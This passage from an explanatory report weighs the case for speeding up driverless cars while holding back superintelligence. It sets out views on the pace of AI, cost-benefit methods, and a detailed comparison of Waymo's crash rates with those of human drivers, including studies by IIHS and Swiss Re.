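# Choosing which AI technologies to speed up and which to slow down: weighing benefits against harms, with driverless cars as the case

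## What it means to speed up some AI technologies and slow down others

Selective acceleration is a policy of speeding up some technologies and slowing down others, according to the benefits and harms of each. *Please let the robots have this one*, an essay in the American opinion magazine The Argument, applies the idea to artificial intelligence. Its author wants US cities to admit driverless taxis, but holds that nobody should let companies build superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability at almost every intellectual task.

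The case for driverless cars starts with road deaths. Nearly 40,000 people died in US traffic in 2024, and crashes kill more than a million people a year worldwide. By one estimate, Waymo, the driverless-taxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, has about 80% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. Cutting American road deaths by the same share would save more than 31,000 lives a year, more than ending every homicide in the country would save. That figure is ambitious, though, because it extends a result about serious crashes in the places where Waymo operates to deaths on every American road, as if driverless cars already did nearly all the driving. Driverless cars could also help people without a license get around, free parents from driving children to practice, and let cities build fewer parking garages.

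A person can consistently want driverless cars and oppose superintelligence, because no one has to be for or against AI as a whole. The author thinks judging AI that way makes no more sense than hating a cure for cancer because AI invented it. A doctor who prescribes penicillin but won't give thalidomide to a pregnant patient applies the same rule to both drugs, that the expected good should exceed the expected harm. Driverless cars have a safety record that researchers can measure, and when they fail, they mostly cause one crash at a time. Superintelligence has no record, and some of the people who fear it think it could kill everyone.

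However, the essay defends driverless cars at length and gives superintelligence only a couple of sentences, so the argument for holding superintelligence back has to come from elsewhere. Weighing each technology's benefits and harms separately also works only if developing one doesn't speed up another. If the money and engineers going into driverless cars also hastened superintelligence, some of the harm from superintelligence would count against the cars. The essay does describe one link between AI technologies, through public opinion. It says people resent the flood of AI-made junk online and harass Waymos because they can't vandalize ChatGPT.

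### Three positions on the pace of AI

The investor Marc Andreessen wants everything to go faster. In his "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" of October 2023, he wrote that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives" and called deaths that AI could have prevented a form of murder. He expects AI to fix causes of death including car crashes, pandemics and friendly fire, according to TechSpot's *Marc Andreessen publishes manifesto*. He also thinks present-day medicine is in the Stone Age compared with what people and machines could achieve together (quoted in Axios, *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause*, 2023). His reasoning is partly economic. Fortune (2023) reported that he believes free markets lift people out of poverty, centralized systems neglect the individual, and markets and innovation together spiral upward without end.

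Others in Silicon Valley share Andreessen's view. *The paradox of AI accelerationism and the promise of public interest AI* (2025), an editorial in *Science*, discusses effective accelerationism, a movement whose adherents consider technological stagnation a greater danger than uncontrolled progress. Some people who argue this way have money at stake. Immerman, whose *Self-Driving Cars* (2025) praised the cars as robots that save lives, works at Andreessen's venture firm, which has invested in Waymo. That is a reason to check the numbers, though they may still be right. The bigger problem is that Andreessen counts the lives AI might save but not the lives it might end, as a commentator in Fortune (2023) pointed out the day after the manifesto appeared.

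It is hard to find anyone who would slow down all of AI. Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging service Signal, comes close, as she reportedly thinks generative AI, the kind that produces text and images, has no good use. Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, wrote the best-known general defense of slowing down, *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), but she is concerned more narrowly with machines that might seize control of the world and destroy humanity. Her first guess on whether to try slowing some AI research is a strong "probably".

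She points out that people around her had spent about 15 years trying to design a perfectly safe superintelligence, yet dismissed stopping a dangerous one as too ambitious, and she sees no reason for the different standards. She also denies that restraint is radical, since societies already hold back human cloning, geoengineering, nuclear power and much medical research, all of which she thinks have real economic value. Progress can stall even when nobody objects. Alexander Fleming noticed the effect of mold on bacteria in 1928, but no one seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939. She concludes from this that the economic forces behind technology are weaker than people suppose.

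The US Food and Drug Administration banned human trials of vaccines against strep A, a bacterial infection, from the 1970s to the 2000s, while by Grace's figure the disease killed 500,000 people a year. The example supports Grace because it shows that a government can hold back a valuable technology for decades, but it equally supports Andreessen because it shows that doing so can be a terrible idea. Grace also raises objections to her own proposal. Less careful developers abroad might take the lead, regulators may not understand what they regulate, and advanced AI might reduce other dangers to humanity by more than the danger it adds.

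Grace uses "slowing down" to include a general fall in AI funding, moving effort from risky work to safer work, and halting some kinds of system until there is strong confidence in their safety. A person could do either of the last two and still support driverless cars. Moving effort to safer work is close to differential technology development, which means influencing the order in which technologies arrive so that protective ones come before dangerous ones. In practice, then, Grace's position is closer to that of the essayist in The Argument than to that of anyone who would slow everything.

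People who choose case by case still need to agree on how to judge each technology. The essayist mostly counts lives and convenience. The *Science* editorial promotes "public interest AI", whose supporters would judge it by whether it is equitable, sustainable and democratically accountable. A product that saved many lives but left one company in control of a city's transport could do well by the first standard and badly by the second.

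Andreessen and the essayist agree about driverless cars, and Grace's argument gives no reason to oppose them. The three disagree about the most capable general-purpose AI, usually called frontier AI. Other people oppose the cars for different reasons. At a tense hearing with Waymo's representatives, Boston city councilor Julia Mejia objected that the service would let people choose not to support humans.

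### Building a technology and releasing it

Developing a technology means building it, and deploying it means putting it into public use. Disputes about AI often mix the two. Andreessen's charge of murder is about development, because it concerns AI that somebody prevented from existing. Boston's dispute is about deployment, because Waymo has already built its cars and will keep improving them whatever Boston does. The essayist calls for deploying the cars and ending the development of superintelligence.

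The right time to step in depends on when the harm arises. A driverless car harms nobody until it is driven, and a company can release it in small steps. Waymo opened in Dallas in February 2026 to people on an interest list and in August to everyone. Waymo's *From the road* (2026) describes plans to test next on the city's freeways with no human driver, as the final step before taking passengers there. If something goes wrong at one of these steps, the company can go back to the one before. But the machine Grace fears would be dangerous as soon as it worked, even if nobody had released it, so a rule that applied only at release would come too late.

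Deployment and development aren't completely separate. Engineers use data from cars on public roads to build the next version, so a city that refuses to allow driverless cars also slows their development a little.

It also matters how general a system is. Driving software does one job, and a city can list most of what might go wrong, such as crashes, blocked streets and drivers losing work. A frontier model can draft a contract, write software, answer a medical question or help a criminal, and people will find uses for it that its makers never listed. This complicates one reply to Andreessen, from the commentator in Fortune who asked whether anyone seriously wants to slow down AI in science and medicine. The question assumes that medical AI is separable from the rest, which is true of a program that only reads X-rays but much less true of a general model, whose medical knowledge comes from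 the same training as its other abilities. Governments can still restrict particular uses of a general model after release, but when they decide whether it should be built, they have to consider all of its uses together.

### What a driverless car is

A driverless car drives itself within set areas and conditions, with nobody ready to take over. Engineers call this level 4, on a scale from 0 to 5 maintained by the standards body SAE International. Levels 1 and 2 are driver assistance. A level 2 car can steer, brake and keep its lane, but the person behind the wheel is still the driver and has to watch the road. A level 3 car drives itself for stretches, and the human must take over when it signals. A level 4 car must bring itself to a safe stop if it can't continue. A level 5 car would be able to drive anywhere a competent person can. The distinction matters for safety evidence because when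 a level 2 car avoids a crash, the human may have prevented it.

Waymo is the largest American operator, with service in 15 US cities as of December 2026. It gives more than 500,000 paid rides a week, up from about 50,000 in May 2024, according to *Waymo开放青少年Robotaxi服务 家庭用户成增长关键* (2026) on the Chinese financial news site 中财网. Tesla runs driverless rides in five cities in Texas and three in Florida. In Las Vegas, passengers can choose among Waymo, Amazon's subsidiary Zoox, and Motional, which Hyundai controls. Motional's service there shows the difference between the levels. TechSpot's *Robotaxi race heats up in Las Vegas as Hyundai and Uber enter* (2026) reports that Motional had tested cars in the city with Uber since 2022, using human monitors aboard who could take control at any moment, and began carrying Uber passengers with nobody behind the wheel only on December 2, 2026.

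Outside the United States, Baidu's Apollo Go is fully driverless in Shenzhen and Dubai. *百度Q3财报* (杨, 2026), an account of Baidu's third-quarter results, gives it a "footprint" of 30 cities, but that seems to include places where it is still testing, such as London. Waymo had planned to start commercial service in London in September 2026, but the authorities had not issued a permit by the middle of that month (Popa, 2026, *Waymo opens driverless rides in Las Vegas, its fourth new US city*).

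The "set areas" are shapes on a map. *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* (Lambert, 2026) described the Los Angeles zone as stretching down the coast as far as Torrance and the Nashville zone as growing south to include the zoo. The conditions mostly concern weather. Most services operate in the Sun Belt, and Waymo, which has started moving into Denver, has warned that severe weather could force it to suspend operations. One reader of the essay in The Argument commented that such cars are still a long way from handling a January drive out of Grand Rapids, Michigan, and are best thought of as a new kind of public transit for certain large cities. This seems a fair correction to the figure of 31,000 lives.

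### How cost-benefit analysis works

Cost-benefit analysis compares the gains and losses from a decision, for everyone it affects, in a single unit, usually money. Governments use it for dams, drug rules and limits on pollution. The analyst counts only differences from a baseline, which is what would happen without the decision, including any other measures people would take anyway.

Most of those differences are uncertain, so the analyst calculates expected values by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results. A one-in-ten chance of losing $1,000 counts as a loss of $100. The analyst also has to include harm to third parties, people who had no part in the decision. A factory's own accounts, for example, leave out the harm to neighbors who breathe its smoke.

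Gains and losses count for less the later they come, which economists call discounting. At a rate of 3% a year, $103 next year is worth $100 today, partly because $100 invested today would grow by then.

Analysts include deaths in the sum by using the value of a statistical life, the amount that official analysis assigns to preventing one expected death. Economists derive it from what people pay for small reductions in risk. Suppose each of 100,000 people would pay $100 to lower their own chance of dying this year by one in 100,000. Together they would pay $10 million, and on average one fewer of them would die, so the value of a statistical life is $10 million. This does not mean that anyone would agree to be killed for that amount.

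Take a hospital that is deciding whether to buy a backup generator for a ward of patients on ventilators. The generator costs $3.5 million and lasts ten years. In the past there was a 10% chance each year of a long power cut, and the staff expect such a cut to kill one patient. But the electricity company is about to bury the local power line whatever the hospital does, and this will halve the chance to 5%. That is the baseline. The generator therefore prevents 0.05 expected deaths a year, worth $500,000 at $10 million each. Its noise and fumes bother the neighbors, who would pay $50,000 a year between them to be rid of it, so the net gain is $450,000 a year. In millions of dollars, at a 3% discount rate:

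−3.5 + 0.45/1.03 + 0.45/1.03² + … + 0.45/1.03¹⁰ ≈ 0.34

So the hospital should buy it, because the benefits exceed the costs by about $340,000. At a discount rate of 7%, the same calculation gives a loss of about $340,000. An analyst who forgot about the buried power line and used the old 10% risk would have found a gain of $4.6 million. The arithmetic is easy, and nearly all of the disagreement is about the inputs.

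A city council deciding on a driverless-taxi company's application faces the hospital's problem with many more unknowns. It needs to know how often and how badly the cars crash compared with the people who now drive the same streets, and whether something cheaper, such as slower traffic, would save those lives anyway. It also needs to know the cars' other effects, such as whether they will add to congestion or get in the way of fire engines, and what will happen to the people who drive taxis now. The council would learn something by waiting a year, but people would keep dying in ordinary crashes in the meantime. It also has to consider how soon anyone would notice if the cars turned out worse than expected, and whether the city could still get them off the road. Some of the people harmed may never ride in one, so the council must decide whose agreement it needs and what conditions to attach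 if it says yes.

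## How much safer driverless cars are than human drivers

Researchers compare driverless cars with human drivers by crashes per mile, because the total number of crashes grows with the fleet. Waymo's crashes in Los Angeles tripled as the company added cars, but its crashes per mile fell (Enrico, 2026, *Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles*). Researchers divide crashes by miles driven for the driverless cars, then do the same for human drivers on comparable roads to get a benchmark. Most of the work, and most of the potential for error, is in making the two rates comparable.

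### How researchers build the comparison

Data on driverless and human crashes come from different records. Companies that run driverless cars must report crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car-safety regulator, and until June 2025 they had to include any contact that caused damage. Human crashes come from police reports, and few people call the police about a scratched bumper. In 41% of the vehicle collisions that Waymo has reported, the impact changed each vehicle's speed by less than 1 mph. Comparing all reported driverless crashes with police-reported human crashes would make driverless cars look far worse than they are.

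Researchers therefore choose outcomes that both records capture fairly well. Waymo mainly uses crashes that injured anyone, those that set off an airbag, and those that seriously injured or killed anyone. It includes injuries to people inside and outside its cars, and counts crashes regardless of who was at fault. It stopped comparing minor-damage crashes after NHTSA changed its reporting rules in 2025, and Waymo (2025) described the human benchmark for these crashes as the least trustworthy available.

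Crash rates for human drivers and driverless cars should also be counted the same way. Suppose two human drivers each travel 100 miles and then hit each other. That is one crash in 200 miles of driving, but each driver has crashed after 100. A driverless car that travels 100 miles and then hits somebody else's car has done no worse, yet it would look twice as dangerous if human crashes were divided by human miles. The human rate should instead be the number of vehicles in crashes divided by miles. Nationally in 2022, police recorded 1.9 crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles.

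The analyst also has to compare driving on similar roads. Waymo uses human crash and mileage records from the counties where it operates, leaves out freeways, and weights each district by how much its own cars drive there. For example, suppose a city's human drivers have two injury crashes per million miles in the suburbs and six downtown. If they do 80% of their driving in the suburbs, they average 2.8 crashes per million miles, but the fair benchmark for a taxi fleet that does 70% of its driving downtown is 4.8.

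NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes go unreported to the police, so Waymo multiplies the human injury-crash rate by about 1.5 to include them. It makes no such correction for airbag or serious-injury crashes, which probably favors the human drivers slightly. Waymo reports 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, and without the correction the reduction would still be about 74%.

### Waymo's results through June 2026

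In late September 2026, Waymo announced its newest figures, which cover 271.3 million miles traveled with no human driver in the vehicle. Its cars had 0.01 serious-injury crashes per million miles, compared with 0.21 for human drivers, and 0.67 crashes causing any injury, compared with 3.77.

| Area | Rider-only miles (millions) | Serious-injury crashes per million miles: Waymo / human | Injury crashes per million miles: Waymo / human | Fewer injury crashes (95% confidence interval) |
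|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five | 271.3 | 0.01 / 0.21 | 0.67 / 3.77 | 82% (79–85%) |
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.01 / 0.10 | 0.56 / 1.95 | 71% (62–78%) |
| San Francisco | 82.4 | 0.02 / 0.39 | 0.67 / 6.71 | 90% (87–93%) |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.00 / 0.15 | 0.86 / 2.49 | 65% (55–74%) |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.00 / 0.17 | 0.52 / 3.25 | 84% (71–92%) |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.00 / 0.22 | 0.81 / 6.44 | 87% (74–95%) |

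These rates amount to about 183 injury crashes and three serious-injury crashes, where human drivers would have had 1,024 and 58. Because chance affects small counts, the table gives 95% confidence intervals, which are calculated by a method that captures the true value about 95 times in 100. These intervals apply the standard statistics for rare events to Waymo's counts and treat the human rate as exact. For serious-injury crashes, the reduction is 95%, with an interval from about 85% to 99%. The interval is wide because there were only three such crashes, but even its lower end is better than the 80% that the essayist in The Argument relied on.

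Waymo's reduction in serious-injury crashes has also held up as its cars have driven more miles. It was 92% at 170 million miles, according to Hawkins (2026), and 94% at 220 million, according to Quartz (2026).

Waymo's injury rate varies little between cities, from 0.52 to 0.86 per million miles, while the human rate ranges from 1.95 to 6.71. The cars' advantage therefore looks largest in San Francisco mainly because human drivers have such a high injury rate on the streets where Waymo operates there. Waymo had no serious-injury crashes in Los Angeles or Atlanta, but the Los Angeles result is stronger evidence of safety. Over the same distance, human drivers would have had about ten such crashes in Los Angeles but only about two in Atlanta, where a fleet no safer than human drivers would still have had none about 15% of the time.

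The advantage of Waymo's cars over human drivers is much greater at intersections than in rear-end crashes. They had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with the 404 human drivers would have had. They had seven with pedestrians against 93, nine with cyclists against 65, and eight with motorcyclists against 43. Rear-end crashes made up almost half of all Waymo's injury crashes, with 88 against the 169 human drivers would have had.

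### The Insurance Institute's check

The best outside check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body that American insurers fund. Its paper *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) corrects for the difference in reporting by removing trivial crashes from the driverless total, rather than adding unreported crashes to the human total.

Three researchers took the reports companies sent NHTSA between July 2021 and December 2024 and merged duplicates to get 977 incidents. They removed those that happened off public roads or while a human was driving, and those that weren't really crashes, such as running over small debris. All three then read the descriptions of the remaining 736 and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported the incident to the police, ignoring the car's expensive sensors and the company name on its side. They answered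 yes or maybe for 159. Of these, 64 involved a Waymo car with no human driver, over about 50 million miles of driving.

Waymo had 1.28 police-reportable crashes per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers, which is 68% lower (confidence interval 60% to 75%). Its rate of injury crashes was 81% lower, but Waymo had only 14 of these, plus seven crashes of unknown severity. If every crash of unknown severity had injured someone, for both Waymo and human drivers, the injury crash rate would be about 75% lower.

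The results varied by city. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the press release for the study, reported reductions of 76% in Phoenix, 71% in Los Angeles and 35% in San Francisco. It reported a rate 4% higher than human drivers' in Austin, though the study gives 3%. The Austin figure means almost nothing, because Waymo had driven only 555,000 miles there and had two crashes, compared with an expected 1.9 for human drivers.

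The San Francisco result is harder to dismiss because it is based on 25 Waymo crashes. It probably differs from Waymo's figure partly because Teoh and colleagues used human drivers across the whole urban area, including Oakland, as the benchmark, while Waymo drove mostly in the city proper, where the streets are busier. Their 35% also includes crashes that damaged only vehicles. For injury crashes alone, the San Francisco reduction in their figures is 76%, much closer to Waymo's 90%.

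Even so, the two human benchmarks for San Francisco differ by a factor of about five. The Institute puts the rate for human drivers at 1.27 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo puts it at 6.71. The correction for unreported crashes accounts for a factor of about 1.5, which leaves a factor of more than three. Most of that presumably comes from Waymo's weighting by district. The weighting is reasonable in principle, since a taxi fleet spends its time in the busiest streets, but it is the first thing to check if Waymo's figures seem doubtful.

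The Institute's study found 81% fewer injury crashes overall and Waymo's data show 82% fewer, but this close agreement is partly luck. The Institute counted 0.28 injury crashes per million miles for Waymo and 1.49 for human drivers, both less than half the corresponding rates in Waymo's data. It left out minor complaints of pain for the driverless cars and unreported crashes for human drivers, and the two omissions roughly cancel. The worst case for Waymo would combine its own broad count of its injury crashes with the Institute's narrow count of human ones. That comparison would be biased against the driverless cars, but it would still show 55% fewer injury crashes for them.

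Teoh and colleagues also help explain the rear-end crashes. In two-vehicle collisions, Waymo's cars rear-ended another vehicle 91% less often than human drivers did, but were rear-ended only 40% less often, since a careful driver can't do much about the car behind. They found a slightly higher crash rate with cyclists than human drivers had, but this was based on only three crashes, and Waymo's later figures show a large reduction.

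The Institute's method relies on subjective judgments about what a reasonable person would report, and the companies had blacked out parts of nearly every crash description. As a check, the Institute compared its judgments with signs that the police had been involved, which appeared in 68% of the crashes it called reportable and 16% of those it didn't.

### Evidence from insurance claims

Insurance claims avoid the problem with police reports. Luigi Di Lillo of the reinsurance company Swiss Re and colleagues at Waymo compared liability claims against Waymo with those against human drivers. A liability claim is a request for one driver's insurer to pay for harm to somebody else, so unlike a crash count, it partly reflects who was to blame.

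Di Lillo and colleagues' first study covered 3.8 million miles. According to Waymo, its cars had 76% fewer property damage claims than human drivers and no bodily injury claims. A larger study, over 25.3 million miles, found 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims. Di Lillo and colleagues then repeated the comparison using only human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021, many of which can brake automatically. The reductions were nearly the same, at 86% and 90%, so the age of the human-driven cars seems to explain very little of Waymo's advantage.

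These studies cover less than a tenth of the miles Waymo has now driven, and Waymo staff helped write them. Still, their results are in the same direction as those from the crash data, and they come from records that people create for a different reason.

### What the data show about deaths

Deaths are too rare for anyone to say with confidence that Waymo's cars cause fewer of them than human drivers do. About 1.1 people die for every 100 million miles of driving in the United States, so human drivers would cause about three deaths in 271 million miles. A fleet exactly as deadly as the average human driver would have roughly a 5% chance of causing none over that distance, so even a record of no deaths would be only borderline evidence that Waymo's cars are less deadly.

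Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, worked this out a decade ago in *Driving to Safety* (2016). If people die at a rate of r per mile, the chance of no deaths in n miles is e^(−rn). To show with 95% confidence that a fleet is at least as safe as human drivers, the company has to drive far enough that a fleet with the human death rate would have only a 5% chance of a clean record. With r at 1.09 per 100 million miles:

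e^(−rn) = 0.05, so n = ln(20)/r ≈ 275 million miles

A test fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at 25 mph, would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Measuring a fleet's death rate to within 20% would take far longer. It requires about 96 deaths, because the percentage error shrinks only with the square root of the number of deaths, and a fleet with the human death rate would have to drive 8.8 billion miles to record that many. Waymo drove about 50 million miles in the second quarter of 2026, and at that pace it would need more than 40 years. Kalra and Paddock concluded that companies can't prove their cars safe by test driving alone and need other evidence before release.

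Waymo's cars had driven just under 275 million miles by the end of June 2026, according to the company's published total, and at their recent pace would have passed that mark in July. At least two fatal crashes have involved its cars. In one of them, in January 2025, a Tesla going about 95 mph hit several vehicles stopped at a San Francisco intersection, including an empty Waymo at a red light, and a 27-year-old man died, according to Humanoid Liability's *Waymo 2025 Incident Tracker*.

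The other death was in Tempe, Arizona, in September 2025. According to Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*, a copy of Waymo's report to the regulator, the Waymo was slowing to turn right and yielding to a pedestrian when a motorcycle hit its rear left corner. The rider fell into the road and another car struck him. Boing Boing's *Waymo autonomous vehicle involved in fatal accident in Tempe, Arizona* (2025) reports that the other car's driver fled and that the Waymo was empty. Particle News' *Motorcyclist dies after Tempe crash involving Waymo robotaxi and hit and run* called this the third fatal US crash involving such a vehicle. The first was presumably in 2018, when an Uber test car with a human monitor aboard killed a pedestrian.

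Neither death appears to be Waymo's fault, but both should be counted because the human benchmark also includes drivers who weren't at fault. The right benchmark is how often vehicles are involved in fatal crashes, which differs a little from deaths per mile. In the Institute's data, human drivers on city streets were in fatal crashes about 2.2 times per 100 million miles, counting every vehicle involved. At that rate, they would have been in about six fatal crashes over the distance Waymo has driven.

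Waymo's serious-injury category includes deaths and contains three crashes through June 2026, so at most three crashes were fatal, unless Waymo is still waiting for a police report. The rates by city imply that two of the three happened in San Francisco and one in the Phoenix area, which includes Tempe, so the two known deaths probably occurred in these crashes. If Waymo's cars were as likely as human drivers to be in a fatal crash, there would be about a 6% chance of two or fewer fatal crashes and about a 15% chance of three or fewer. That is encouraging, but it doesn't meet the usual standard of proof. With two deaths already, the RAND method would require about 580 million miles to meet it.

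The best reason to expect fewer deaths is the fall in serious injuries, since many of the same mistakes cause both. The cars also don't speed, drink or look at a phone. Waymo simulated real fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, with its software in place of one of the drivers. The software avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who had set them off, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. Simulations are weaker evidence than miles on the road, and this one came from the company. Deaths also might not fall along with injuries if the software had some rare fault that killed people without first causing many less serious crashes.

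### Limits of the comparison

Waymo has an obvious interest in these figures and wrote most of the studies, but journals have peer-reviewed its methods and anyone can download the underlying data. The law also requires it to report every crash that injures someone or sets off an airbag. Waymo publishes its mileage voluntarily, and the Institute had to rely on that mileage too. But if Waymo's cars were no safer than human drivers, it would have to be overstating its miles about threefold to produce the Institute's 68%, and more than fivefold to produce its own 82%.

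The results apply to city streets. Waymo leaves freeways out of its benchmark because it has too few freeway miles to compare, and the Institute left them out too. In the areas the Institute studied, 22% of police-reported human crashes happened on freeways. Crashes at freeway speed are more dangerous, and how the cars would perform at that speed can't be judged from the street data. According to Quartz, analysts have also objected that the cars drive only on city roads that the company has already mapped.

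None of the five areas gets much snow, so the figures don't show how safe the cars would be in a Michigan winter. Waymo also doesn't adjust for time of day, because it has no hourly figures for human mileage. About 41% of the Waymo crashes in the Institute's study happened in the dark, compared with 27% of the human ones. If Waymo's taxis do more of their driving at night, when people crash more often, the comparison understates how much safer they are.

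The human benchmark includes drunk, drowsy and distracted drivers. That is the right comparison for a city that wants to know what happens when Waymo replaces ordinary traffic. A stricter benchmark is better for a sober, attentive person deciding whether to take a Waymo home, and for a city where most Waymo passengers would otherwise have taken a taxi. There are no good public figures for the miles that sober people or taxi drivers cover. But if impaired and distracted drivers caused half of the serious-injury crashes in the benchmark, and removing them left the total miles unchanged, human drivers would still have had 29 such crashes to Waymo's three, or 90% fewer for Waymo.

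Empty cars also make the injury figures look better, because a Waymo often has nobody in it to be hurt, while a human-driven car always has at least a driver. Nearly half the miles Waymo now drives in California carry no passenger, according to *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). Of the 64 Waymo crashes in the Institute's study, 31 involved an empty car, and these were less likely to injure anyone. Part of the fall in injuries therefore comes from empty seats rather than better driving. But Waymo points out that airbags go off whether or not anyone is sitting behind them, and crashes that set off an airbag in any vehicle fell by 82% as well. Empty seats also can't explain why the cars injure so few pedestrians.

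A low average crash rate can hide weaknesses in particular situations. In January 2026 a Waymo car struck a nine-year-old near an elementary school, causing minor injuries, and NHTSA (2026) opened an investigation. Waymo has also had to recall its software because of how its cars behaved around stopped school buses. Neither problem would visibly change a crash rate over hundreds of millions of miles, but parents have good reason to care about both.

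Critics also ask why cities with so many Waymos haven't become safer. *Waymo Is Not In The 'Vision Zero' Toolbox* (Streetsblog NYC, 2026) reports that San Francisco's traffic deaths went from 26 in 2023 to 27 in 2025, and injuries from 2,896 to 2,907. There are still too few Waymos for these totals to show whether the cars are safe. In 2024 Waymo drove 13.5 million miles in San Francisco, while people drove about 10.5 billion on the non-freeway roads of the wider urban area. Deaths in a city of San Francisco's size also vary by several a year through chance. But the totals are evidence against any suggestion that Waymo has already made the city's streets noticeably safer.

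### Tesla, Zoox and the Chinese operators

Waymo is the only large American operator that publishes its driverless mileage, as Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* pointed out. The others have to report their crashes but not their miles, so outsiders can't calculate their crash rates. For example, Teoh and colleagues counted ten police-reportable crashes for Zoox through 2024, but we can't judge whether that is a good record without knowing how far the cars had driven.

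The same gap makes it impossible to compare Tesla's driverless taxis with Waymo's or with human drivers. Tesla's customers have driven a great many miles with its driver-assistance software, but those miles can't fill the gap because a human was supervising. For Baidu's Apollo Go and the other Chinese services, there seems to be no public study that compares their crashes per mile with those of local human drivers, as Waymo and the Institute have done. This lack of data isn't evidence that any of these companies is dangerous.

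Other companies' driverless cars may not be as safe as Waymo's, because companies use different sensors and software and decide differently when a car is ready to drive without a human. Cruise, the driverless-taxi company that General Motors owned, ran its cars on many of the same San Francisco streets as Waymo and under the same regulators. In October 2023 one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path, and the company took its driverless fleet off the road that month. Cruise didn't publish enough mileage data to compare crash rates. But Teoh and colleagues judged that its cars were, or may have been, the main cause of 22% of their police-reportable driverless crashes, compared with 16% for Waymo's. With so few crashes, that gap could easily be chance.

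Teoh and colleagues caution that their results for Waymo may not hold in cities where it has yet to operate, and the company's published comparison covers only five of the areas it now serves.

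## Weighing the benefits of driverless cars against their harms

The crash rate is only one part of the comparison a city has to make. For each million miles that driverless cars drive, the full sum is:

Net benefit = (crashes avoided × cost per crash) + time gained + mobility gained − added traffic − emissions − obstruction of emergency crews − lost privacy − extra cost of the vehicle

Researchers have good measurements only for crashes. Official tables give a price for an hour of travel and for the delay that one more car causes, but researchers can only guess how much extra driving there would be and how much people would value not having to drive. Nobody has a convincing price for a blocked fire engine or for cameras that film everyone on the street. Drivers' lost income is mostly a transfer to other people, so it affects who gains and who loses more than it affects the total.

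### What the avoided crashes are worth

Waymo's cars have 3.10 fewer injury crashes per million miles than human drivers, including 0.20 fewer that seriously injure or kill someone. American analysts normally value such harms using figures from the US Department of Transportation (USDOT). Its *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), with figures updated in March 2026, puts the value of a statistical life at $14.2 million in 2025 dollars.

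USDOT values injuries as fractions of a death. *Implementation Grant Project Area Crash Data* (2026), its note for cities seeking street-safety grants, treats one death as equal to 10.5 incapacitating injuries, so each incapacitating injury is worth about $1.35 million. Guidance from USDOT (2024) valued a "possible injury", the mildest category, at $118,000 when a life was valued at $13.2 million. The same fraction of the current value of a life is about $127,000.

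The 3.10 crashes already include the 0.20 serious ones, so the analyst has to subtract those before pricing the rest. That leaves 2.90 milder crashes. If each of them slightly hurts one person, and each serious crash incapacitates one, the saving per million miles is:

2.90 × $127,000 + 0.20 × $1.35 million ≈ $640,000

That is 64 cents a mile. Waymo estimates that its cars had prevented 841 injury crashes by June 2026. At this rate, preventing those crashes would be worth about $170 million.

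A quicker method gives a higher answer. USDOT's average value for an injury crash of any severity is about $354,000 in 2025 dollars, so avoiding 3.10 of them per million miles is worth $1.10 a mile. This average already covers serious injuries, so adding the 0.20 serious crashes separately would count them twice and inflate the result by about a quarter. The average probably also overstates Waymo's benefit, because Waymo's human benchmark includes unreported crashes, which tend to be mild. The average fits the Insurance Institute's figures better, because they exclude unreported crashes. Those figures show 1.21 fewer injury crashes per million miles, worth 43 cents a mile.

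In these figures, a death has the same dollar value as an incapacitating injury. Waymo's cars have been in two known fatal crashes, where human drivers would have been in about six. If that difference is real, it would add about 19 cents a mile. Crashes that only damage vehicles make little difference, since USDOT values them at $9,500 each.

USDOT's tables imply a much smaller benefit. They list the crash costs that a car imposes on others as 1.8 cents per urban mile, which is about a tenth of total crash costs, according to an accompanying note. The total would then be about 18 cents, and cutting it by 82% would save only about 15 cents a mile. Waymo's benchmark is higher partly because it gives extra weight to the busy streets where the company's taxis work. The saving there may well be 64 cents a mile, but it is probably smaller on ordinary suburban streets.

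All of these values also apply to one more driverless car joining today's traffic. When two human drivers collide, replacing either of them might have prevented the crash, so each replacement gets full credit, even though replacing both would prevent only one crash. Nationally there are 1.9 crashes for every 3.3 crashed vehicles, which suggests that a complete switch to driverless cars would save only about 60% as much per mile.

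### How much extra driving would cancel the gain

People who don't have to drive may travel more, and each extra mile carries some risk. At Waymo's measured rates, injury crashes would return to their old number if driving grew about 5.6-fold (3.77 ÷ 0.67 ≈ 5.6). Injury crashes fall as long as at least 18 of every 100 driverless miles replace human-driven miles. The confidence interval for Waymo's injury reduction, 79% to 85%, gives a break-even point between 4.8-fold and 6.7-fold growth. Even in the comparison least favorable to Waymo, with 55% fewer injury crashes, driving could double without increasing injury crashes.

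In the Bloomberg article *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*, David Zipper (2026), who studies transport policy at MIT, gives a gloomier example. He supposes that driverless cars are 20% safer than human drivers and increase total driving by 30%. Crashes then rise by 4%, because 0.8 × 1.3 = 1.04. He is right that safety per mile isn't the same as safety per person, but 20% is far below what either Waymo or the Insurance Institute found. With an 82% reduction per mile, 30% more driving would still leave 77% fewer injury crashes.

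Congestion is a more serious problem for the cars, because an extra mile delays other people even if nobody crashes. USDOT puts the congestion cost of an extra urban car mile at 14.3 cents in 2023 dollars. Noise adds 0.2 cents and local air pollution about 1.3, for a total of roughly 16 cents. Let h be the crash cost of a mile driven by a human, d the crash cost of a driverless mile, and e these other costs of an extra mile. If driving grows by a factor of G, the gain disappears when:

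h = Gd + (G − 1)e, so G = (h + e) / (d + e)

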